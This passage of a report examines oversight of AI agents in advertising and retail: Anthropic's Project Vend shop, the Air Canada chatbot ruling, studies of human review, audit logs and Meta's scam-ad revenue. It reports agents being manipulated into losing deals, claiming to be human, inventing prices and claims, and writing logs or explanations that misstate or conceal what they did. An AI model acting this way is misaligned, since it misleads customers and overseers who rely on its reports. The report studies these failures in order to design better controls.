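Salesforce has since given its agents more freedom of another kind. In September 2026 it introduced seven agents that pursue a goal over weeks instead of a single chat (Rijo, 2026, *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats*). Six were generally available, while Hunter, which contacts new customers, was due to stay in a pilot until November. According to InfoCom's *Dreamforce 2026* (2026), these agents can change their plan when the data changes. Code may therefore fix how an agent calculates a discount while the agent has more freedom to choose whom to contact next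 month. A business that checks only the scripted steps could miss that larger decision.

### Project Vend

Anthropic has tested what happens when customers try to talk an agent into a bad deal. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI company Andon Labs let a version of Claude, named Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the instructions that the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, Claudius was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers over Slack, the office messaging system.

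The shop lost money. Employees persuaded Claudius to grant discounts and to sell goods, notably tungsten cubes, for much less than they cost. The agent also once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic's first *Project Vend* report concluded that "we would not hire Claudius", although the agent was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes a much better business, with branches in New York and London and few weeks at a loss. Anthropic had switched to newer models and added several tools. Claudius could now track customers and orders, see what the shop had paid for each item, and send payment links so that customers paid before it ordered anything. It still couldn't pay for purchases itself, so a person had to be involved in each one.

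Anthropic considers making Claudius follow procedures one of the most effective changes. When someone requested a new product, Claudius now had to research the price and delivery time before answering. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, which were more realistic. These procedures were instructions to the model, so the case shows that instructions can greatly improve an agent's ordinary work, although they did less against people trying to fool it.

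A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. It announced that it had to approve all financial decisions and that no price could leave a margin below 50%. After its arrival, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the shop lost the full revenue from the sale in both cases. Anthropic suspects the shop made money in spite of Cash. Cash and the shopkeeper agent ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its weaknesses, so Cash's approval was a poor substitute for a minimum price set in code.

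A price check would not have caught some failures. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Both agents were ready to proceed until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Another employee claimed that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Claudius accepted this without evidence, then announced that a staff member, Mihir, had been elected as the actual chief executive. A discount rule that relied on the model to judge who is a manager would fail for the same reason.

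It is hard to tell how much each change contributed, because the models, tools and instructions all changed over the same months. The employees had also begun to tire of asking for deals, which would have reduced discounts even without the other changes.

A staff shop probably exaggerates how often customers try to manipulate an agent. Many of the customers were testing Claudius for fun, and they knew more about language models than most shoppers do. Anthropic also had not trained the model as a shopkeeper or added special defences against manipulation, as a commercial vendor might. But only a few snacks and metal cubes were at stake. If one customer of a large retailer found wording that got a 30% discount, thousands of others could be using it the same day. Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* also got free goods when Anthropic let them run the same test in their newsroom.

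Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it behave like a friend instead of a merchant. The sales-trained models in *Moloch's Bargain* had the opposite fault and invented claims to win customers. A business needs to guard against both faults, and a maximum discount does not prevent false claims.

### The Air Canada ruling

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false statement involves Air Canada. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used a chatbot on the airline's website while looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot said that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought tickets there and back for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars in total and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.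 The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that stated this policy.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and carelessly made a misleading statement, and that relying on the statement was reasonable and caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He considered the chatbot part of the website and Air Canada responsible for everything on it.

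The link to the correct policy did not excuse the airline, because Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of a website more than another or check them against each other. He calculated that the bereavement fares would have cost $979.48 with taxes and charges, and awarded the $650.88 the customer had paid above that. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

The ruling establishes less than its reputation suggests. It comes from a small-claims tribunal and, as Business Law Today notes, is not a court decision. The law lecturer Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it low-level and thought its analysis superficial. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so a better-prepared company might have done better. The airline also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case doesn't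 establish that a language model was involved. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, saw the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

The reasoning still matters to the shoe shop because it doesn't depend on the technology. If the sales agent offers a building firm 25% off while the website gives a maximum of 10%, pointing to the website may not be a sufficient defence. The firm would have a weaker claim if the agent had offered $140 boots for a dollar, because it would be harder to argue that the firm reasonably believed the offer.

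Responsibility is harder to assign for an agent inside a Google ad. Rivers relied on the chatbot being part of Air Canada's own website, but Business Agent for Leads runs in Google's ad, on Google's model, and the advertiser supplies only the source material. If the agent gives a wrong answer from an accurate page about boots, the ruling doesn't directly settle whether the shop or Google is responsible.

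## Approval, spending limits and logs in practice

Businesses that give AI agents access to their advertising budgets mostly describe the same safeguards. A person approves changes, a cap limits spending, and a log records what the agent did. There is much less evidence of how well they work, and most of it comes from people supervising agents that do other kinds of work.

### What advertisers and agencies say they do

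In December 2025, agency executives at a conference seemed to agree that AI agents should stay out of the transaction between buyer and seller, according to Digiday's *Media Buying Briefing*. They preferred to use agents to plan campaigns and organise the results. When the conference met again in May, some brands and agencies were already buying ads through agents, and much of the discussion was about what rules to set (Digiday, 2026).

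The drug company Bayer caps spending by the AI tools that optimise its campaigns and requires people to oversee and approve any change an agent recommends. Glenniss Richards, a senior director of digital media there, said one reason for caution is that a bot would favour established data providers, because Bayer has far more data on their returns than on those of new ones. When her team wanted to test new partners, the money went unspent. A spending cap doesn't fix this, because the bot already spends too little on new partners. Bayer would need to reserve part of the budget for them.

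Emily Proctor of the agency OMD expected that agents might start making optimisation decisions in the second half of 2026, but with "a need for a human to sign off on that work". Other agency executives at the conference mentioned the risk of agents inventing CPMs (prices per thousand times an ad is shown). A buyer who trusts an invented price could accept a bad deal or reject a good one.

Several executives at WPP Media, another large agency, have described its rules. *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Elizabeth Harden told an industry panel that no task should be fully autonomous. In June, Digiday's *Humans at the helm, agents in the loop* reported that WPP's buyer agent needs explicit human sign-off to commit money or activate a campaign. In October, Lauren Wetzel spoke of "approval thresholds" for decisions with a financial or activation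 impact, according to Digiday's *As agencies push agentic media future*. These statements are compatible only if a person can be "in the loop" without approving each step. For example, an agent could compare ad space under loose supervision but need permission to buy it.

WPP is also cautious because agents' abilities are limited. Emily Lai, another WPP Media executive, said that 80% to 90% of campaigns are too complex for AI to handle alone, according to AdExchanger's *Autonomous Ad Buying Just Ain't Ready Yet*.

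All of these accounts come from companies describing themselves, often to an audience that includes clients. Brinsa, a consultant, suggests checking them by asking whether a campaign can go live before the person approves it. If it can, the approval rule depends on everyone remembering to follow it. He adds that the system should require new approval after any material change. If a manager approves a $5,000 campaign at noon and the agent raises the budget to $8,000 at 12:05, the earlier approval should no longer count.

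### Stated comfort and actual use

StackAdapt, an advertising platform, published a survey in August 2026 on how much authority marketers would give AI. The research firm NewtonX questioned 500 marketing and advertising professionals in May and June, and StackAdapt separately surveyed 187 of its own clients. Rijo (2026), in *Only 6% of marketers act on in-platform AI recommendations, StackAdapt finds*, gives the main results:

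| What the AI does | Respondents comfortable with it |
|---|---|
| Recommends an action, and a person decides | 90% |
| Prepares an action for a person to approve | 89% |
| Acts within rules that people set | 78% |
| Operates autonomously once its performance is proven | 50% |

Rijo interprets the last figure as a worry about who is accountable for the outcome, since the question assumed good performance. That is plausible, but respondents may also have doubted that past performance would last, since a system that did well with sandals in June could do badly with boots in December.

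Only 6% said they almost always act on the recommendations they see inside advertising platforms. The most common reason for ignoring one, which 42% gave, was that it seemed generic or irrelevant. The 6% is compatible with the 90%, because a marketer can welcome suggestions and still reject most of them. The 6% also leaves out anyone who follows half of them, and it is self-reported, so it may not match what people actually do.

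The research company Gartner surveyed 1,300 senior marketers in April 2026 and found that 56% of companies were introducing AI tools without clear usage policies, according to Digiday's *Media agencies build audit tools to prevent AI agents from overcharging*. A usage policy can cover anything from which chatbot staff may use to how much they may spend on it, so the figure doesn't mean that 56% of companies let agents spend freely. StackAdapt sells AI advertising tools and Gartner sells advice about technology, so each has a commercial interest in the gap it reports.

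Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that agents take through software, made by customers using Anthropic's Claude models. Nearly half were for software engineering. Sales was one of several fields that each made up no more than a few per cent. Cosmic, a software vendor, cites Anthropic's chart as showing 4.4% for marketing and copywriting and 4.3% for sales and customer records. Agents that write software make many calls for each job, so marketing's share of all agents in use could be higher than its share of calls.

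Across all fields, 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer. Claude made these classifications and sometimes detected a human who wasn't there, so Anthropic treats the figures for human involvement as upper bounds. The data cover only Anthropic's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and people may have reviewed some of the work later without Anthropic being able to see it.

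### Why an instruction to stay within budget can fail

Brinsa calls an instruction telling an agent to stay within budget "a request" and a spending cap in the platform that makes the purchase "a control". An agent can try to follow the instruction and still overspend.

Suppose the shoe shop runs one ad set on Meta and tells its agent to spend no more than $5,000 this month. By the last morning the shop has spent $4,600, so the agent sets the daily budget to the remaining $400. But Meta may spend up to 75% more than a daily budget on any one day, so the shop could pay $700 for that day and $5,300 for the month.

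The agent could also rely on yesterday's spending figure or lose track of the instruction during a long session. If the shop gives two agents the same instruction, each could spend $5,000 without disobeying it.

If the shop instead gives the ad set a lifetime budget of $5,000, Meta's software tracks spending and stops the ads at that limit, even if the agent has misunderstood it. The agent could still exceed the limit if its login lets it raise the budget, so the shop should check the agent's permissions as well as the amount.

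A spending cap limits how much an agent can spend, but not what it spends the money on. Under a $5,000 cap, an agent could still put the full amount into one untested idea.

### Spending before anyone can judge the result

Popov, in *Who Eats The Spending Gap When Agentic Spend Outpaces Proof Of Impact?*, gives an example in which staying within budget is not enough. An agent managing $200,000 of a brand's money starts spending $1,000 an hour on an untried combination of streaming television and ads on retailers' sites. The first usable sales results take 48 hours to arrive. By then the agent has spent $48,000, less than a quarter of its budget, on a change that nobody could assess. Even those results are incomplete, because money spent in the last few hours has had little time to produce sales.

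Popov suggests a second limit, a "risk budget" for each untested change. With a risk budget of $12,000, the agent has to stop after 12 hours and wait until the results meet a standard everyone agreed on beforehand. If the new mix wastes a fifth of the money, the brand loses $2,400 instead of $9,600.

The cap also makes the test less informative. If a sale costs about $20 in advertising, $12,000 buys around 600 sales and $48,000 around 2,400. Chance alone would typically move the 600 by about 4% and the 2,400 by about 2%, so a small improvement would be harder to detect with the smaller budget. The brand could also spread the same $12,000 over the full 48 hours, at $250 an hour. The test would then cover two whole days, which matters if people buy at different times of day.

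Popov wants the risk budget set where the agent cannot raise it, or restart the count by moving money to a new channel or handing the job to a second agent. The brand also has to add up the money at risk across its tests, since four changes at $12,000 each again put $48,000 at risk. If the evidence is late, the agent should pause by default. The waiting period has to suit the goal, because a two-day test would be too short for a campaign meant to pay back over months.

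The column argues from an invented example and gives no data on how often agents act before their results are in. But delayed sales are normal in advertising, so the problem can occur even when the agent makes no error.

Stopping the agent also doesn't recover money it has already committed. A contract can shift some of the loss to the seller. TikTok, for instance, gives eligible campaigns ad credits when their return falls below 90% of the daily target. Popov notes that TikTok excludes any day on which a campaign is paused, so an advertiser who stops a failing campaign may lose that day's credit.

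### More changes than a person can check

If an agent proposes 40 changes an hour and each takes three minutes to check, an hour of its work needs two hours of review. After an eight-hour day, it has proposed 320 changes and one reviewer has checked 160, leaving another full day of review. A bid the agent proposed at the end of Monday, based on Monday's stock, would wait until the end of Tuesday.

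A second reviewer would solve this but add another salary. A single reviewer could also keep up by cutting each review to 90 seconds, but would be more likely to miss something. Brinsa points out that when checking takes longer than doing the task by hand, the business has to count the checking time against the time the agent saves.

### How well people find an agent's errors

Reviewers miss a lot even when they have enough time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, using Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. Users can edit its plan, take over, and approve irreversible actions. The agent displays its steps with written summaries and screenshots.

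In the first study, people supervised three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it instead. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. An invented CPM (cost per thousand impressions) in a media plan is a similar error, because the number looks plausible and the person checking the plan may not realize the real one is missing.

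In another task, the agent's log recorded that it had added three items to a food order. The participant believed the log, but the browser showed only two items.

The second study tested three ways of summarising finished work. Participants saw an answer and had to decide whether it was correct:

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
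| Text with links to the evidence | 52% | 83% |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

The flowchart may have done badly because it made the agent's work look sensible. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The comparison is rough because each display was used for different tasks, and the gap between 39% and 65% is only six judgements out of 23. The checklist also took the longest to use.

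In the third study, the researchers built a new display around requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A business that measured only review time and reviewers' confidence would have concluded that the new display worked.

All three studies are small, and their participants worked at a large technology company and knew about agents. None of the tasks involved advertising, and a media buyer may be better at spotting a strange CPM than these participants were at spotting a strange ticket price. But in the last two studies, people knew their job was to judge whether an answer was correct, which made them more attentive than someone who has already handled dozens of approval requests that morning.

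A list of an agent's assumptions could still help, because a list of its steps might not show how it interpreted an instruction. When the shoe shop told its agent to raise bids on the "best three" ads, the agent had to choose whether to rank them by click rate, sales or return. A line reading "Assumption: 'best' means highest sales" would show the shop that choice before it approved anything.

### Lost attention and skill

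Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents gradually makes people worse at supervising them. Their position paper reviews earlier research and reports no new experiment.

They also argue that people who face repeated requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading what they approve. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and to agree with a recommendation more readily if they see it before forming their own view. A reviewer could guard against this by estimating the right budget before opening the agent's proposal, though each check would take longer.

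The other part concerns the operator's skill. Mitchell and colleagues draw on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared they are when it fails. A media buyer who has not set a bid for two years may have little idea whether $2.30 is too much for a click on "leather boots". Mitchell and colleagues also warn that careless approvals could become training data for later models, creating a feedback loop.

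Their evidence comes largely from aviation, medicine, programming and writing, and they do not measure how quickly a marketer's judgement declines. The effect on attention seems more likely to apply to marketing, because it requires only a long queue of similar requests.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports new data from interviews with 17 experienced software developers. The developers set restrictions before the agent started, planned with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. They also took shortcuts to save time, such as assuming code was correct because it had passed its tests. A marketer could make the same mistake by assuming a command is sensible because its dry run succeeded.

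Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did, and interviews can't measure how many errors the developers missed. The two papers are not fully independent evidence, because Samir Passi co-wrote both.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue, adding deliberate pauses at important decisions, and having people keep practising the work itself. A business could test its reviewers by planting known errors among the requests, provided that the system blocks the errors from going live. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the manager learns that the reviewer missed eight, which approval records alone would not show.

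### What an audit log records

The agency Rise has been testing media-buying agents with a supermarket client since June 2026 and uses an audit log that PubMatic built. PubMatic's Harry Tong told Digiday that the log records when each change was made, what it was and how it was made, for example through the user interface. Rise uses the log to see when agents go outside the limits the agency has set.

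Klaudia Smykowska of Rise said she can also ask the agent why it made a change and what its "thought process" was. Its answer is less reliable than the time stamp because, if a language model writes the explanation, it may be a plausible story made up afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which the reasons agents gave did not match what had driven their actions, and in which agents' reports concealed failures.

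The missing item in the food order shows why the source of a log matters. A log written by the agent can repeat the agent's mistake, so Rise would do better to compare it with the advertising platform's record of what changed. Speakers at one industry conference repeatedly made a similar point, that "an agent shouldn’t evaluate its own work", according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*. PubMatic mainly helps publishers sell ad space, so a buyer that relies on PubMatic's log should probably keep its own copy.

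The log also omits the cost of running the agent. Developers charge for language models by the token, a short piece of text. An executive at the agency Dept said some staff had used 1.5 million tokens in a day. Rise estimates its costs from licences, tokens and staff time, using what one of its executives called "a very rough math equation". An agent could stay within the client's media budget and still cost the agency more than it saves.

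### Which actions a person can undo

An undo button restores a setting but can't reverse what happened while the wrong one was in force.

| Action | What a person can do afterwards | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a bid | Restore the old bid | The cost of clicks bought at the higher price |
| Raise a budget | Restore the old budget | The money already spent |
| Pause an ad | Switch it back on | The sales missed in the meantime |
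| Publish an ad | Take it down | What people saw and may have believed |
| Send an email or a chat reply | Send a correction | The original message, and any promise in it |

The damage from a bad bid grows with time. If a bid makes the shop pay 30 cents too much for each click and it gets 40 clicks an hour, the mistake costs $12 an hour, or $720 if nobody notices over a 60-hour weekend. An email mistakenly offering 25% off to 1,000 building firms does most of its damage at once, and a correction ten minutes later may reach people who have already forwarded the offer to their finance department.

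Anthropic's figure of 0.8% should therefore not reassure advertisers too much. An advertiser can reverse a budget change but can't undo the spending that has already happened under it. Even 0.8% of Anthropic's sample is about 8,000 actions.

### Approving everything, approving by risk, or monitoring

At an Advertising Week session covered by Digiday, David Dworin of the advertising technology company Freewheel said that most agent systems either require a person to approve everything or use very specific controls to keep the agent from causing problems. He said the industry was still "working up the comfort and maturity curve".

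Approving every action makes sense for a new agent with a small workload. The reviewer can take account of events such as a product recall that morning, and learns what the agent tends to get wrong. At 40 changes an hour, the reviewer will probably start clicking "accept" without checking. Anthropic argues that laws and standards should not require approval of every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position because it sells agents, which are worth more to customers when they need less supervision, but the experiments on error-finding also support it.

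Approval by risk lets reviewers focus on the decisions that need their attention. WPP Media's thresholds and the "sliding scale" of oversight that Rebekah Shalit described at the agency dentsu are both examples. Suppose 36 of the agent's 40 changes are small bid adjustments and four are budget increases or customer emails. A reviewer with an hour who checks only those four can spend ten minutes on each and have 20 minutes left.

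It is hard to decide which changes are small enough to skip approval. If the shop requires approval only for bid increases above 10%, an agent could raise a bid by 9% ten times and more than double it. The rule should therefore apply to the total change over a day. Fixed code has to apply the rule, because an agent that misunderstands a change may also misjudge its risk. A person who never sees the small changes won't notice when many of them are slightly wrong.

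With monitoring, the agent acts without waiting for approval while a person watches and can stop it. Anthropic's data from Claude Code, its programming agent, suggest that people move towards monitoring as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without approving anything in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, but acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The data don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

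Anthropic notes that software is also unusually easy to monitor because people can test code before releasing it. A marketer can't test an email on a customer and then withdraw it. Monitoring works much better for bids, but at night, when nobody is watching, the shop would need software that pauses the agent when, say, an hour's spending reaches twice the normal amount.

In an international report on AI safety, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list auditability, interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles for managing agents. A shop could have a complete log and a working stop button but nobody who checks the log or decides when to press the button.

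The shoe shop can combine these methods. It could let the agent adjust bids within an enforced cap and have someone read the platform's change history each morning. A person would approve budget increases and any email that offers a discount, and a risk budget would pause each new idea until its results arrived.

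## What platforms control, and where their interests differ from advertisers'

The shoe shop's spending cap, approvals and change history run on the platform's software and apply only to the shop's own settings. The platform makes other decisions for every advertiser at once.

| What the platform decides | What the advertiser can do about it |
|---|---|
| How the ranking model scores an ad | Change the ad, the bid or the target |
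| Which features are on by default | Turn them off, where there is a switch |
| Whether an ad passes review | Edit the ad or ask for another review |
| Who has to prove their identity | Supply the documents |
| Whether to suspend an account | Appeal to the platform |
| Which results appear in reports | Compare them with its own sales records |

Only the last of these remedies works without the platform's cooperation.

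### Ad review, from submission to appeal

When the shop submits a boots ad to Meta, software checks it before it runs. Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards* says the check may cover the ad's text, pictures, video and targeting, as well as the page it leads to. The check usually takes less than 24 hours, but in a filing under the European code on disinformation, Meta describes an automatic 24-hour hold on all ads. A shop planning a one-day sale should therefore submit its ads well ahead.

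If Meta finds a violation, it rejects the ad and may also restrict the ad account, the business's page or the employee's own account. The shop can edit the ad, which Meta then reviews as a new ad, or ask Meta to review the original again. Meta can also review an approved ad again while it is running.

The first check of ads is mostly automated, but staff review some. In an older statement quoted by Innovation Village, Facebook said it relied more on human reviewers for appeals but was already looking for ways to automate them.

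Google has moved further towards instant decisions. By the end of 2025, it was reviewing most new Responsive Search Ads as soon as advertisers submitted them, according to its article *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*. Google assembles these ads from headlines and descriptions that the advertiser supplies. It planned to extend instant review to more formats in 2026.

European law makes Meta publish how much of this work its software does. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) includes removals of ads and shop listings from Facebook and Instagram in the European Union between January and June 2025. The percentages here are calculated from its totals:

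| Reason for removal | Items removed | Share removed automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Medical and healthcare products | 2,475,374 | 99.7% |
| Restricted goods and services | 2,478,668 | 87% |
| Fraud and deception | 451,570 | 61% |
| Social issues, elections or politics | 236,684 | 34% |

Software can recognise a banned medicine from a picture or a name. Fraud is harder to detect because an honest discount and a fake one may look identical, which is probably why people handled a larger share of fraud removals.

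The table leaves out violations that nobody found, but outside groups give some idea of these. Debunk.org, a Lithuanian organisation whose reports Meta must prioritise under EU law, estimated that its reports led Meta to remove about 5.9 million scam ads in 2025, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026). Those ads had passed the first check and reached users. The estimate is far above Meta's half-year count of fraud removals, perhaps because Debunk.org counted every ad linked to the 26,255 pages that Meta took down.

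Ordinary complaints may be less effective. The European consumer organisation BEUC says Meta rejected nearly 43% of the reports of illegal ads that BEUC's members submitted in a study, according to Fakti.bg's *Meta does not do enough to protect users from fraudulent ads*.

### What the published figures leave out

Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* states that Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads in 2025, over 99% of them before anyone saw them. People could still have seen up to 83 million of them. The report also claims that Google blocked over 99% of "policy-violating ads" before they ran. This is a stronger claim, because the first percentage covers only the ads Google caught and doesn't depend on how many it missed.

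Advertisers also need to know how often the platform suspends honest businesses. Google says it cut incorrect suspensions by 80% in 2025 but doesn't say how many there were or what share of all suspensions they made up. It also suspended fewer accounts, 24.9 million compared with 39.2 million in 2024, according to PPC Land. If the 80% refers to the number of mistakes, part of the improvement came from suspending fewer accounts, and the share of suspensions that were wrong fell by about 69%.

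Meta's error rate is even less useful to a suspended advertiser. Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content people produced in a quarter. For 200 billion items, 0.1% would be 200 million mistakes. Because the rate is a share of all content posted rather than of removals, an advertiser with a rejected ad can't use it to estimate the chance that the rejection was wrong.

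Platforms also check who is behind ads. In Australia, 98% of the ads people saw on Google in 2025 came from advertisers whose identity it had checked, according to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*. Under its standards, Meta may require extra verification from advertisers who behave suspiciously or sell in categories that attract scammers. A verified business can still publish a false claim, but investigators have a better chance of finding the business afterwards.

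### When the seller also sets the bids and counts the sales

Google and Meta can sell an ad, choose the advertiser's bid through automated bidding, and report how many sales followed. A hiking magazine that sells an ad to a boot shop also wants a high price, but it doesn't decide how much the shop offers or count the boots the shop sells.

This is a conflict of interest even if nobody cheats. Measurement involves many judgements, such as how long after a click a purchase still counts. Suppose 400 of the shop's customers buy within a week of clicking, and another 200 take longer but buy within a month. A one-week limit gives the campaign 400 sales and a one-month limit gives it 600. The shop may be able to choose the limit, but only from the options the platform offers.

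The platform also has reason to report accurately, because an advertiser whose reports show excellent returns while its bank balance falls will eventually cut its budget. This protection works slowly, and works badly for a business whose sales would have grown even without the ads.

An ordinary report omits incrementality, meaning the sales that would not have happened without the ad. If a customer who has already decided to buy boots clicks an ad on the way to the website, the purchase counts as a conversion even though the ad did not cause it.

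A holdout test measures the difference. Suppose the system picks 200,000 people to see the boots ad and then withholds it from a randomly chosen half. The campaign costs $10,000, and the average order is $100.

| | Group shown the ad | Group without the ad |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Buyers | 1,000 | 800 |
| Conversions the platform reports | 600 | 0 |

The platform credits the ad with 600 sales because those buyers clicked on it. But 800 people in the group that didn't see the ad also bought, so the ad added only about 200 sales. At least 400 of the 600 credited customers would probably have bought anyway.

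The reported return is 6 ($60,000 divided by $10,000). The return on added sales is 2, below the 2.5 that the shop needs to break even at a 40% margin. After the cost of goods and ads, the campaign made $14,000 based on the platform's figures but lost $2,000 based on the holdout.

The holdout result is an estimate too. Allowing for chance, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 117 to 283 added sales, a return of 1.2 to 2.8. The campaign probably lost money, but the shop can't rule out a small profit. If the test were a tenth of the size, with 100 buyers in one group and 80 in the other, the plausible range would run from slightly below zero to 46 added sales, and the test would hardly help.

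Automated bidding can make this problem worse because it learns from reported conversions. Suppose that of every 1,000 regular customers, 100 buy if they see the ad and 90 buy if they don't. Of every 1,000 newcomers, 30 buy with the ad and 10 without. The ad adds 10 sales among the regulars and 20 among the newcomers, but a system that attributes every purchase to the ad would bid more than three times as much to reach the regulars. The shop can reduce this overbidding by excluding existing customers or giving their purchases a lower value.

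### Who paid for the evidence

The best-known results for automated campaigns come from the companies that sell them. Google paid for the TransUnion study. Meta ran its own A/B tests, which compared two ways of running ads but did not compare either with running no ads. Neither the study nor the tests give an independent estimate of added sales.

Work by Burtch and colleagues, most of them Meta employees, supports the holdout method, but a business that uses it still depends on the platform to withhold the ad and report the result.

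The shop can run a cruder test without that help. It could pair similar towns, toss a coin to decide which town in each pair sees the ads, and compare its own sales records for a month. The test is possible even in Advantage+, where location is one of the few firm limits left. But sales vary from town to town for many reasons, and a small retailer may not sell enough boots in each town to see an effect.

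Google is offering advertisers more analysis of its own. Digiday's *Trust becomes the product*, published after Google's May 2026 announcements, reports that the company will add Meridian, its open-source marketing mix model, to the paid version of Google Analytics. A mix model estimates each channel's effect from how past sales rose and fell with spending. Meridian has the advantage that outsiders can inspect its code. But if the shop always advertises boots most heavily in November, when people buy boots anyway, a model may have trouble separating the effect of the ads from that of the weather. A holdout avoids this problem because it compares groups with and without the ads over the same period.

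An anonymous agency executive told Digiday that gains within Google's AI ad systems are small and slow, and that clients "don’t trust that AI built by media owners will deliver". One executive's opinion can't establish how large the gains are, but it suggests that some clients would value an outside test.

### Reuters' findings on scam ads

The conflict is clearest with scam ads, which bring in money that honest advertisers and the public both wanted Meta to turn away. Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads*, published in November 2025, draws on internal Meta documents from 2021 to 2025. In late 2024, Meta estimated that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. According to another document, Meta showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, counting repeat showings of the same ad.

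Meta's software estimated the chance that each advertiser was a fraud. The company banned an advertiser only when that estimate was at least 95%. It charged likely scammers below that threshold more to win an auction, a policy called "penalty bids" in the documents.

If the estimates are accurate, the threshold shows how Meta weighed banning honest advertisers against letting frauds keep advertising. Out of 100 advertisers with a 90% chance of being frauds, 90 would be frauds and 10 would be honest. Meta would let all 100 keep advertising to avoid banning the 10 honest ones, who would also pay the penalty.

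A higher price discourages scammers and also makes up for part of the lost business. If a penalty raised the price by 50% and suspected scammers bought 40% fewer ads, Meta would lose only 10% of its revenue from them. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told Reuters that the aim was to reduce scam advertising and that tests after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower overall ad revenue.

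Other documents describe limits on enforcement. In the first half of 2025, the team that vets suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million. Revenue lost from honest ads blocked by mistake also counted toward that limit. Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from only the scam ads it thought carried the greatest legal risk. Small advertisers could promote financial fraud until Meta had flagged them at least eight times, and some large accounts collected more than 500 strikes without losing access.

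Meta's written rules were also too narrow to cover many scams. When Singapore's police sent the company 146 examples, staff concluded that only 23% broke its policies. The rest included fake concert tickets and implausible discounts of 80% on designer clothes.

Stone said the documents gave "a selective view". He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, and said Meta had later reached a lower figure, which he declined to share. He also said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far that year.

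Some of this defence is reasonable. A lower threshold would suspend more honest businesses, and the shoe shop would not want to lose its account in November because software rated it 80% likely to be a fraud. But instead of banning an advertiser, a platform could hold its ads until it proved its identity, which Meta's own standards allow. The penalty bids also show that Meta could identify suspects and treat them differently in every auction. On the evidence of these documents, Meta was technically able to restrict the system further, and concern for revenue influenced how much it did.

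A month later, Fortune (2025) reported on another investigation, which found that about $3 billion of Meta's $18 billion in 2024 revenue from Chinese advertisers came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. Rob Leathern, who ran Meta's business integrity work until 2019, told Fortune the findings showed a tension between revenue growth and harm to consumers.

### Lawsuits, Brussels and Meta's response

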